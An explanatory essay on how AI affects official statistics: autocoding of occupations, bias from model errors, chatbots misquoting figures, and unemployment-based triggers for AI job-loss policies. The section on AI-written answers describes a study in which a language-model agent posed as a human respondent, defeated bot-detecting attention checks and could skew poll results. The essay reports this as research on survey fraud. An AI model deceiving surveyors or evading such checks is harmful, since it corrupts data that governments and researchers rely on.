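A person codes a report when the software's probability for its best code falls below a cutoff. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how BLS chose that cutoff. It tried every threshold from 0 to 100 percent, using the software's code above the threshold and the staff code below it, and kept the one that produced the codes closest to the experts' codes. With a cutoff of 80 percent, for example, a report that the software rates 95 percent likely to describe a registered nurse keeps the software's code, while a report on a firefighter/paramedic, with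 50 percent on each code, goes to a person. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that codes rated 95 percent likely are right about 95 percent of the time.

In 2014 the Bureau of Labor Statistics automatically assigned 26 percent of occupation codes in its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) and none of the other codes. By 2019 software assigned between 71 and 94 percent of each type, according to the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The share has since fallen sharply twice, first in 2020, when it dropped from 90 to 65 percent for occupations and by about 20 points for most other codes. Covid-19 cases, which the training data lacked, may have contributed, but they don't explain why the share fell most for occupations.

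The second drop probably came from a new injury classification. In 2023 the share for the nature of the injury fell from 95 to 72 percent and the shares for the other injury codes fell by 8 to 15 points, while the share for occupations rose. Measure and Oh both use the example of a janitor who slips on a wet floor, and in Oh's later slides the codes for the fracture, the fall and the floor have changed but the occupation code has not. Measure had warned in 2017 that after a new classification BLS would not have enough reports coded the new way to train its software, and that staff might have to take over again until it did.

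### Language models at the Census Bureau and abroad

The Census Bureau has put a large language model into production. The American Community Survey collects over 2 million written answers about jobs each year. Until 2012, clerks reviewed all of them. The bureau then introduced software that matched the answers to a dictionary of phrases, but clerks still had to code about 70 percent.

*From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced it in late 2025. The bureau built the system by training Llama, a language model that Meta released for others to adapt, on answers that clerks had coded in 2024. It predicts industry and occupation together, so an employer's name that includes "hospital" makes it more likely to predict a health-care occupation. It can choose only from the bureau's lists of codes, so it cannot invent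 one.

The bureau accepts the model's codes when the model assigns them a probability of at least 0.82. At that threshold, about 6 percent of the accepted codes are wrong, which is also the highest error rate the bureau allows its clerks. The share of answers for which the software assigns both codes rose from 28 to 52 percent, so clerks receive about 500,000 fewer cases a year.

The savings could shrink in two ways. The model takes the easy cases and leaves clerks the harder ones, and Beckhusen and colleagues warn that clerks may refer more of these to specialists. The model also learned from clerks' codes, so it probably learned their habits along with their knowledge.

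*Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes CodIA, an automatic coder that Statistics Spain built for industry codes. Spain's tax agency and social security ministry use the same codes, and statisticians increasingly reuse records from both. A coding error can therefore return to official statistics through a source that looks independent.

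Product names are even harder to code, and they matter for price indexes based on shops' sales records. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites a model that Montbroussous and Monziols tested in 2024. It coded 97.4 percent of a prepared test set correctly, but only 41.4 percent of spending at discount stores whose products nobody had coded before. The second percentage counts money spent, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. A model may do worse on next year's products than on test data, which usually resemble the data it learned from.

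### How these errors differ from clerks' errors

Replacing a model can affect an agency's figures more than replacing a clerk, because each clerk codes a small part of the data, while a new model can change every code at once. BLS moved from logistic regression to one kind of neural network in 2018 and to another in 2021. If two models treat doubtful cases differently, the published totals shift in the year of the change, even if the new model is better. Totals can also shift when the division of work between staff and software changes, because the two may tend to choose different codes. In 2020, the software's share of injury codes fell by a fifth, and staff coded more of the data.

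Clerks' mistakes also tend to cancel out, at least in part. Suppose a survey in which each record stands for 1,000 workers includes 3,000 customer service agents and 3,000 administrative assistants, whose job descriptions often sound alike. Clerks miscode 6 percent of each group as the other, so 180 records move each way and both totals stay correct. The next year nobody changes jobs, but the agency switches to a model that also miscodes 6 percent of the 6,000 records. The model codes 300 agents as assistants and only 60 assistants as agents, so the survey shows 240,000 fewer agents and 240,000 more assistants than the year before.

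| | Customer service agents | Administrative assistants | Codes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 3.00 million | 3.00 million | |
| Coded by clerks | 3.00 million | 3.00 million | 6% |
| Coded by the new model | 2.76 million | 3.24 million | 6% |

The table appears to show that 240,000 customer service jobs disappeared in a year, a fall of 8 percent in an occupation that many people expect AI to replace. The 90 percent margin of error on the change is only about 4 percent, so a researcher would conclude that the loss was real. If the agency keeps the model, the employment level stays wrong, but growth in later years is roughly right. The false loss looks like the sudden shock that people studying the effects of AI are looking for.

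New jobs cause a different problem. The occupation list has no code for chatbot supervisors, so the model picks the nearest one, and may well give it a high probability because the words "customer" and "supervisor" fit. If insurers cut 100,000 agents and hire 60,000 chatbot supervisors, and the model codes them all as customer service workers, the official figures will show only a loss of 40,000 customer service jobs. Clerks have to use the same list, but they can report an unfamiliar job title that keeps appearing. They now have fewer chances to notice one, because they read 500,000 fewer cases a year.

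Beckhusen and colleagues acknowledge that their model can struggle with new job titles and takes a long time to update. They also tested a system that searches a list of codes for the closest match in meaning. Staff could add new terms to it without retraining, but it sometimes returned wrong matches that looked plausible. The classifications themselves also change slowly. The monthly household survey still codes industries to a list from 2022, according to the Census Bureau's *Industry and Occupation Classification*.

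### Answers written by AI

Coding software can only work with what respondents write, and some respondents may be programs. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes online surveys by itself. Westwood gave a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, a prompt of about 500 words and an invented identity with an age, education, income and home state. The program kept a record of its answers and used it when answering later questions. It typed one key at a time, with occasional typos.

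Westwood's AI program for answering surveys passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Posing as an 88-year-old woman, it reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because her children were grown. Its most obvious slip was knowing 75 percent of US state capitals, which is implausibly high. Westwood could also instruct it to push a poll's result in a chosen direction.

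The study shows that such fraud is possible and cheap, and current models are much stronger than o4-mini. It provides less evidence of how common the fraud is. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a company that pays people to take surveys, in which 34.3 percent said they had used AI on questions that required a written answer, but those were real people taking a shortcut, which is a different problem.

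People cannot volunteer for official surveys, so these surveys are much better protected against invented respondents than the online panels that Westwood warns about. If a poll of 1,500 volunteers splits evenly on a question, adding 150 fake respondents with the same opinion moves the result from 50 to nearly 55 percent. An attacker would need to control about 9 percent of the replies to the US household survey to move a result that far. They would have to take over several thousand households that the Census Bureau had picked from its list of addresses, and get past interviewers who visit or telephone.

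Surveys that people or firms complete online are the most exposed. They include the successor to Britain's Labour Force Survey, the Census Bureau's survey of firms' AI use and, if BLS and the bureau go ahead in 2027, the online version of the US household survey. The agency still chooses the sample, so the main risk is that a selected person lets an AI assistant fill in the form. If true unemployment is 4.5 percent, and a tenth of respondents use assistants that report everyone as still holding their last job, measured unemployment would be 4.05 percent. The error in percentage points would grow during a wave of layoffs, because more of those answers would be wrong.

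Some AI-written survey answers are acceptable because an agency can check them against existing records. In the Census Bureau pilot, for example, a language model converted Amazon's internal records into survey answers. No such records exist for a question about what a manager expects from AI next year.

### Replacing respondents with simulated ones

If language models can imitate respondents this well, an agency short of money might ask whether it needs real people. Researchers are testing this idea. Gerard reports that Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, suggested at a federal statistics conference that models could help test questions and decide which questions to ask each person. She also warned that models may reproduce what researchers expect to hear.

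The OECD cites a test by Bisbee and colleagues (2024) that compared AI-generated survey answers with those of real respondents. Of the statistical relationships estimated from the AI-generated answers, 48 percent differed significantly from those in the real data, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt produced different answers three months later because the company had updated its model. The test used models from 2023, and newer ones may imitate people better, but an agency that depended on a company's model would still risk a break in its series with every update.

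Verasight, a polling firm, has compared survey answers simulated by AI models with those of 1,500 American adults, looking at overall percentages, subgroups, individual people and questions that are not in the models' training data. The last comparison matters most for official statistics, because a model trained on past surveys can describe an economy like the past one, but governments need surveys most when the economy departs from past patterns.

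AI can estimate the current state of the economy before official figures come out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four AI agents with web search predict 16 US indicators every hour for six months, stopping before each official release. Overall, the agents were about as accurate as professional forecasters, and the best, GPT-5, tied with Bloomberg's consensus of economists.

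These estimates are impressive and could give early warning between releases. But the agents work from published data and news, much of which comes from the same agencies. If a government stopped its surveys and relied on the agents, the agents would lose many of their best sources, and nobody could check their predictions against survey results.

### How accurately chatbots repeat official figures

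General-purpose chatbots also often give plausible but incorrect versions of published official figures, according to *StatGPT*, an IMF paper by Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026). In one test, the researchers asked ChatGPT 25 times for the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, a table of 56 numbers published in the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*.

According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), ChatGPT was right 34 percent of the time when the researchers repeated the question in one conversation, and 17 percent when they started a new conversation each time. These must be shares of individual numbers, since 34 percent of ten tables isn't a whole number. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the IMF report, accuracy fell to 14 percent, though they tried this only five times.

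Two other tests had similar results. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* describes how the Market Research Society (MRS) asked several chatbots for Britain's GDP in 1973. All the answers were plausible, but few were right, and no chatbot was right repeatedly, according to MRS's *Inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools for extracting data*. In a US government pilot, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered none of the questions about a federal spending database and 2.1 percent of those about a set of local health data, FedScoop reports.

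Headline figures seem much easier for AI agents to get right. As a check on their method, Zhao and colleagues kept their agents answering for five days after each release, and the answers quickly settled on the official number. An agent that searches the web will find this month's unemployment rate in hundreds of news reports, but old figures, detailed tables and revised series appear in far fewer places.

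A chatbot can mislead users by accurately quoting an official figure that has since been revised. For example, BLS first estimated that the US added 139,000 jobs in May 2025, but cut the estimate to 19,000 two months later. The OECD points to a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and did not mention a retraction in any of the 6,510 assessments.

Agencies are trying to solve this by connecting chatbots directly to their databases. In the IMF's StatGPT, the language model only translates a question into a database query, and the official database supplies the number. The US pilot used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, 2026) announced the results in May, and FedScoop reports that accuracy rose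 to 95 percent on both datasets. The Census Bureau has been developing such connections too, according to NISS's *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data*.

A direct connection prevents invented numbers, but the model can still query the wrong series, for example nominal growth when the user meant real growth, so agencies also have to describe their data better. US law already requires machine-readable data, meaning files that software can open. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group of experts from US agencies, wants data to become "machine-understandable", with each item carrying its definition and context. In *AI Readiness Case Study*, Plehn-Dujowich, Shaffer and Marsh (2025) assessed BEA's data against this standard and recommended richer descriptions. They work for BrightQuery, which develops tools for this purpose, so they have an interest in the recommendation,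 but better descriptions are still needed.

### Would the agencies' standards catch these errors?

The federal committee's framework for judging data covers utility, objectivity and integrity. Agencies that use AI can also follow the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body. *When AI Enters Federal Statistics* (2026) finds that neither framework refers to the other and that both have gaps. Agencies' own rules are more specific. BLS compares its software with experts, keeps people involved and holds back a sample of cases for regular retesting, and the Census Bureau has its 6 percent limit.

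| Error | Would the usual checks catch it? | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model shifts the series | Only if staff compare totals as well as accuracy | Code a full year both ways and publish the difference |
| Errors lean one way | Probably not | Have experts recode a large sample from the affected occupations |
| Old categories absorb new jobs | No, because the experts use the same list | Count unfamiliar job titles and publish them |
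| An assistant fills in the form | Attention checks would not | Compare answers with tax records, or call some people back |
| Simulated respondents miss a change | Yes, while a real survey continues | Keep the real survey |
| Chatbots misquote a figure | No, because the checks end at publication | Test the main chatbots regularly |

The 6 percent limit would not have caught the false fall in customer service jobs, because the clerks and the model had the same error rate. A test like BLS's would probably miss it too. A random sample of 1,000 from the 100,000 records would include about 60 agents and assistants, of whom only three or four would be miscoded, too few to show whether most errors go in the same direction. If experts recoded 1,000 records from only those two occupations, they would find about 60 errors, 50 in one direction and 10 in the other.

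Agencies have begun some of the better checks. Beckhusen and colleagues compared how the old and new coders distributed answers across industries and occupations. Gerard reports that Laughlin, who heads the Census Bureau's work on these codes, wants agencies to know where errors concentrate and how they affect published statistics. America's DataHub (2025), a research partnership with the federal government, called for a standard set of questions and correct answers to test how well language models reproduce federal statistics.

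The cheapest improvement would be to keep running the old automated coder alongside the language model. The Census Bureau's old coder takes 20 minutes, compared with about six hours for the language model, so the bureau could publish both sets of totals for several years at almost no extra computing cost. Having experts recode enough records to see which set is more accurate would cost much more and require the experienced staff that the agencies have been losing.

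## Rules that act on official numbers

Governments already tie many payments to official prices and unemployment rates, and recent proposals would do the same for job losses caused by AI. If a new model for coding occupations made 240,000 customer service jobs seem to disappear, researchers could ordinarily question the figure before anyone acted on it. But if a law automatically started payments once an occupation lost 5 percent of its jobs, the error would trigger them.

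### Payments tied to prices

US Social Security benefits, which go mainly to retired people, rise each January by this formula:

increase = (average price index for July to September ÷ average for the same months a year earlier) − 1

The index is a version of the CPI for urban wage earners and clerical workers. Its average rose from 308.729 in 2024 to 317.265 in 2025, so benefits rose 2.8 percent in January 2026. If prices fall, benefits stay the same. Benefits total roughly $1.6 trillion a year, so an error of 0.1 percentage points changes them by about $1.6 billion. BLS recalled staff during the 2025 shutdown to finish the September index because of this formula.

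The Treasury's inflation-linked bonds follow the main CPI, with a lag of about three months:

amount owed = amount lent × (price index now ÷ price index at issue)

BLS never published an index for October 2025, but the Treasury's rules already contained a formula for a missing month. It assumes that prices rose at the average monthly pace of the past year:

324.800 × (324.800 ÷ 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604

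Anyone could calculate this figure from the September index, and the Treasury is not allowed to replace it later. BLS had no such formula for rents and carried earlier rents forward, which left its index about 0.1 percent too low until April 2026. Retirees lost nothing, because the error was gone before the months used to adjust Social Security benefits. But the Treasury used the January and February indexes to repay bonds maturing that April, so the holders of those bonds permanently lost about $1 per $1,000.

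### Benefits that start at a set unemployment rate

Regular unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks in most US states. The Extended Benefits program adds more weeks when a state's unemployment passes a threshold and has risen recently.

| Statistic | Threshold | Required rise | Extra weeks | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment rate, 13-week average | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | 13 | All |
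| Insured unemployment rate, 13-week average | 6% | None | 13 | Optional |
| Total unemployment rate, three-month average | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years | 13 | Optional |
| Total unemployment rate, three-month average | 8% | The same | 20 | Optional |

The insured rate is the number of people drawing regular benefits as a share of jobs covered by unemployment insurance. It comes from administrative data, so it has no sampling error, but it falls when people use up their benefits without finding work.

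The required rise would cause trouble if AI permanently reduced employment. Suppose a state's total unemployment rate jumps from 4.5 to 7 percent and stays there. For the first two years, 7 percent is well above 110 percent of the earlier 4.5 percent rate. In the third year, the rates used for comparison are also 7 percent, so the extra weeks of benefits stop even though just as many people are out of work. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress temporarily let states compare against a third earlier year.

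Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that unemployment insurance was built for temporary job loss, not major structural change.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee votes on interest rates and follows no formula, though its members consult several. The best known is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

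interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which GDP exceeds what the economy can sustain without rising inflation. It can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* reports that over three decades, estimates made at the time missed the gap by an average of 1.2 percentage points and had the wrong sign in nearly one in five quarters. In the Taylor rule, an error of 1.2 points changes the interest rate it prescribes by 0.6 points.

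AI makes it harder to write a formula. Brookings cites a survey in which economists forecast growth under three scenarios for AI progress. Disagreement about what a given scenario would do to the economy explained roughly 50 times as much of the variation in their forecasts as disagreement about how fast AI would advance.

Judgment helps only with errors the committee understands. The Richmond Fed points out that if policymakers know unemployment is overstated by 0.2 points, they can subtract that amount. If they do not know the size of the bias, they may have no better option than to act as if there were none, and may get worse results.

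### Proposed triggers for AI job losses

According to Brookings, shaping AI's effects on the economy was barely on the federal policy agenda until 2026. Several plans now tie support or taxes to the severity of job losses.

Anthropic (2026) published the most specific proposal of this kind in June. Its main trigger is the national unemployment rate, which would activate policies in three tiers. At about 5 percent, the government would set up investment accounts for citizens and insure workers against pay cuts. At about 10 percent, it would automatically extend unemployment benefits in every state and support displaced workers who have used theirs up. At that point, Anthropic would also support regulating how fast firms replace workers. The top tier, for unemployment above historical peaks, would bring lasting income support and possibly new taxes.

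OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds", but does not specify the thresholds. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas early and exploratory. Fortune (2026) reports that a House bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and others would tax major AI companies and raise the rate automatically if unemployment climbs. The revenue would fund jobs in construction and care.

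*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* would start a tax after six straight months of job disruption, measured by unemployment, underemployment and lost wages, at levels not seen since the Great Depression. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Marinescu combines insurance for workers displaced by AI with a small payment to everyone that could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a House candidate's plan to pay people a dividend if AI greatly raises productivity.

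| Proposal | Trigger | Does the statistic exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, middle tier | Unemployment of about 10% | Yes, monthly |
| Anthropic, top tier | Unemployment above historical peaks | Yes, but the peak is unclear |
| OpenAI | "Defined thresholds" of disruption from AI | No official measure of AI's share |
| House bill | Rising unemployment | Yes, monthly |
| *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* | Depression-level disruption for six months | Only its parts |
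| Marinescu, universal payment | Scarcity of jobs across the economy | Several measures, no agreed one |
| Bores | Large productivity gains from AI | Productivity yes, AI's share no |

Anthropic's top tier could begin at very different unemployment rates, depending on which historical peak is used. The official monthly rate peaked at 14.8 percent in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25 percent. The unemployment rate also falls when people stop looking for work, a problem that matters most in a long crisis. In a labor force of 170 million, 17 million unemployed people make a rate of 10 percent. If 1.7 million of them give up looking, the rate falls to 9.1 percent, and the middle tier could switch off without anyone finding a job. Anthropic also wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for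 them.

Should a trigger try to isolate AI's effects? The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes special programs for AI and prefers a general safety net, because nobody knows which jobs will go. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes OpenAI for suggesting aid for displacement in particular industries, and compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct program that limited help to workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, likewise argues that policymakers can act without knowing how large or fast the displacement will be.

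A general trigger is easier to measure because nobody has to determine why each person lost a job. But it would miss job losses concentrated in one group. The fall in young workers' employment found in the payroll study would raise the national unemployment rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, even if every affected worker looked for work. A trigger for a particular group would respond to such losses, but its figures would be less precise because they come from fewer people.

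### How often a trigger would misfire

Suppose a law starts support for young office workers when their estimated unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points higher than a year earlier. The estimated change has a standard error of 0.3 points, meaning that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 0.3 points of the true change. If the true rate has not changed, a false alarm requires an error of at least 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67 standard errors, which happens in 4.8 percent of months.

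If the months were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0478)^12 = 44%

The monthly errors are not independent, because the household survey interviews the same homes for several months running. If one month's sample happens to include too many unemployed people, most of them will still be in it the next month. If errors in neighboring months have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further month, the chance of a false alarm in a year is just under 40 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, it is a little under 30 percent.

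Correlated errors also make false alarms last longer. With a correlation of 0.5, a false alarm has a 24 percent chance of repeating the next month, compared with 4.8 percent if the errors were independent, so waiting for a second month gives less protection than it seems to.

Averaging three months reduces the standard error to about 0.23 points. False alarms then occur in under 2 percent of months and about one year in ten. The cost is delay. If the group's true unemployment rate jumps by 0.8 points in January and stays there, these are the chances that each month's figure passes the trigger:

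| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single month | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Three-month average | 16% | 56% | 90% |

A delay of a month or two matters little to someone already drawing 26 weeks of regular benefits, but much more to a graduate who has never had a job and so does not qualify for them.

A real rule of this kind gave a false signal in 2024. The economist Claudia Sahm had proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous year. The average crossed that threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed, although the rule was designed to detect one. Payments would not necessarily have been wasted, because unemployment had risen.

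The problem is worse for smaller groups. The household survey would include only about 60 young programmers, so the standard error on a yearly change in their unemployment rate would be around 4 points. A 0.5-point trigger would go off in about 45 percent of months even if their true rate had not changed. Watching many groups also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten groups the size of the young office worker group, and independent errors, at least one would give a false alarm in 39 percent of months.

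### Who gains from moving the number

A government that has to pay out when unemployment reaches 10 percent would prefer a rate of 9.9 percent, as would companies whose taxes rise at the same threshold. Unemployed workers and the opposition would gain from a rate of 10.1 percent. None of them would need to falsify data to influence the rate. For example, a government could put 1.7 million unemployed people into full-time courses, and if they stopped looking for work, the rate would fall from 10 to 9.1 percent. Retraining is a sensible policy at that point, but it could end the other support that the 10 percent rate had triggered.

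AI companies have influence through the data they choose to share and the advice they give. The Federal Reserve set up a task force on productivity and jobs in 2026, led by the investor Marc Andreessen, Charles Jones of the Anthropic Institute and Asha Sharma of Microsoft. Senator Warnock's office objected in its *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) that all three have direct financial ties to the AI industry. The Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh, replied to such criticism in July that he had looked for the best experts anywhere. They may be the best experts, but their employers would have a lot at stake in any tax that depended on measured job losses.

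Making payments gradual weakens the motive to manipulate the estimate. If $10 billion of support begins at a rise of 0.5 points, changing the estimate from 0.49 to 0.51 triggers all of it. If support grows steadily from nothing at 0.2 points to the full amount at 0.8, the same change adds about $0.3 billion. A gradual scale also makes false alarms less expensive. The House bill's rising tax rate could work this way.

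### Designing a better trigger

Using several indicators can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a law requires two out of three indicators to cross their thresholds, and each has a 4.8 percent chance of a false alarm and an 84 percent chance of catching a real rise. If their errors are independent, the combined rule gives a false alarm in 0.7 percent of months and catches 93 percent of real rises. Unemployment, underemployment and participation all come from the household survey, so their errors are related and the gain would be smaller. A better combination would take one indicator each from that survey, insurance claims and payroll tax records.

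Administrative data remove most sampling error, but insurance claims leave out new graduates and freelancers, and wage records arrive months late. Wage records are therefore better for confirming or ending support than for starting it.

An independent committee could certify that a trigger had been met, but it might take too long. The committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. A certifier with wide discretion would also attract the kind of pressure Andreas Georgiou faced in Greece. It would be safer for BLS to publish the calculation on its usual calendar and for the certifier only to check, within a few days, that BLS had followed the published method.

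Laws tied to official numbers also need a rule for missing data. No unemployment rate exists for October 2025, so a law requiring six straight months above a threshold would have left courts to decide whether the gap restarted the count. Legislators could follow the Treasury's example and write a fallback formula into the law. Six straight months is a hard test to pass even with complete data. If the true rate is one standard error above the threshold each month and the errors are independent, all six estimates will exceed it only about 35 percent of the time.

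How a law should handle revisions depends on what the money is for. The Treasury keeps using the first published price index even if BLS later changes it, which suits bonds because investors need a final price. Payroll job counts can change substantially, and one benchmark revision removed 862,000 jobs. A law tied to those counts could start support on the first estimate and adjust later payments without asking families to return money. Legislators also have to decide what happens when an agency changes its method. The household survey is due to move partly online in 2027, which could change measured unemployment even if actual unemployment stayed the same. The law could require the agency to run both methods at the same time and move the threshold by the difference, which would avoid a dispute like the one over Argentina's rebased GDP.

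### The Federal Reserve's task force on data

Warsh wants the Fed to rely less on the existing figures. In April 2026 he told senators that the data for judging inflation were "quite imperfect" (Money and Banking, *How Should the Fed Measure Inflation?*). In June he announced five task forces, including one on data. Its leaders are the economists Raj Chetty of Harvard and Kevin Murphy of Chicago, and Doug McMillon, the former head of Walmart (Federal Reserve, *Data Sources*, 2026). Their job is to evaluate new sources and changes in method that would give policymakers more accurate and up-to-date information.

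The groups use Fed staff but work independently, and the most consequential changes would probably need the approval of Warsh's colleagues, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* (2026). Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reported that Warsh expected them to share their early thinking in the fall and mostly finish by the end of the year. The productivity and jobs group held a conference in San Francisco on November 16, which Warsh introduced (Warsh, *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*, 2026).

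The best argument for private data is that they can show prices and quantities together. If the price of coffee rises 10 percent and shops sell less of it, the likely cause is a poor harvest, which higher interest rates cannot fix. If shops sell more, demand has risen, and higher rates might help. No US agency systematically records both price and quantity for the same sale, but shops' checkout records, known as scanner data, contain both.

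Money and Banking, an economics blog, recommends that the Fed buy scanner data before the next government shutdown, since private sources kept running through the last one. The blog's *What Should the Fed Measure?* cites Harvard researchers who collect about 350,000 prices a day from five large retailers. Their data showed separately how the 2025 tariffs affected foreign and American goods, which no official series does.

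Collecting prices more often would help much less. In its summary of the blog's posts, Brookings estimates that sampling error accounts for only a few percent of the variation in inflation around its trend. Scanner data also provide little information about rents or the services AI is most likely to change.

Some of the enthusiasm for alternatives to official data comes from people with less reason to be careful. Axios' *A different way to view the Fed* (2026) calls talking to contacts at big stores and banks "less imperfect" than BLS surveys, but nobody else can check what those contacts say. Morning Consult (2026), which sells an alternative, complains that official data arrive late and are later revised.

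The Fed could become less accountable to the public if it used private data to judge its own success. It promises 2 percent inflation, and people can hold it to that only if they know which measure it is judged by. Brookings therefore recommends a familiar headline figure that is rarely revised, and a separate estimate of the trend, with published methods, for setting rates. The Dallas Fed's trimmed mean, which drops the largest price changes each month, shows the risk of using one measure for both purposes. Brookings estimates that from 2021 the trimmed mean understated the trend by perhaps a third of a percentage point. A chairman who wanted to cut rates could switch to such a measure and make inflation look a third of a point closer to the target without falsifying any data.

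A Fed governor said in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2024) that public and private data complement each other, and that using private data was no criticism of the statistical agencies. Using both is the sounder approach, because private sources need official figures to correct their unrepresentative samples. The Fed also pays for its own operations, so it could buy commercial data while BLS keeps shrinking. Brookings wants the Fed to ask Congress to fund the statistical agencies to link prices and quantities themselves. That would take longer than buying the data, but the public would get the results too.
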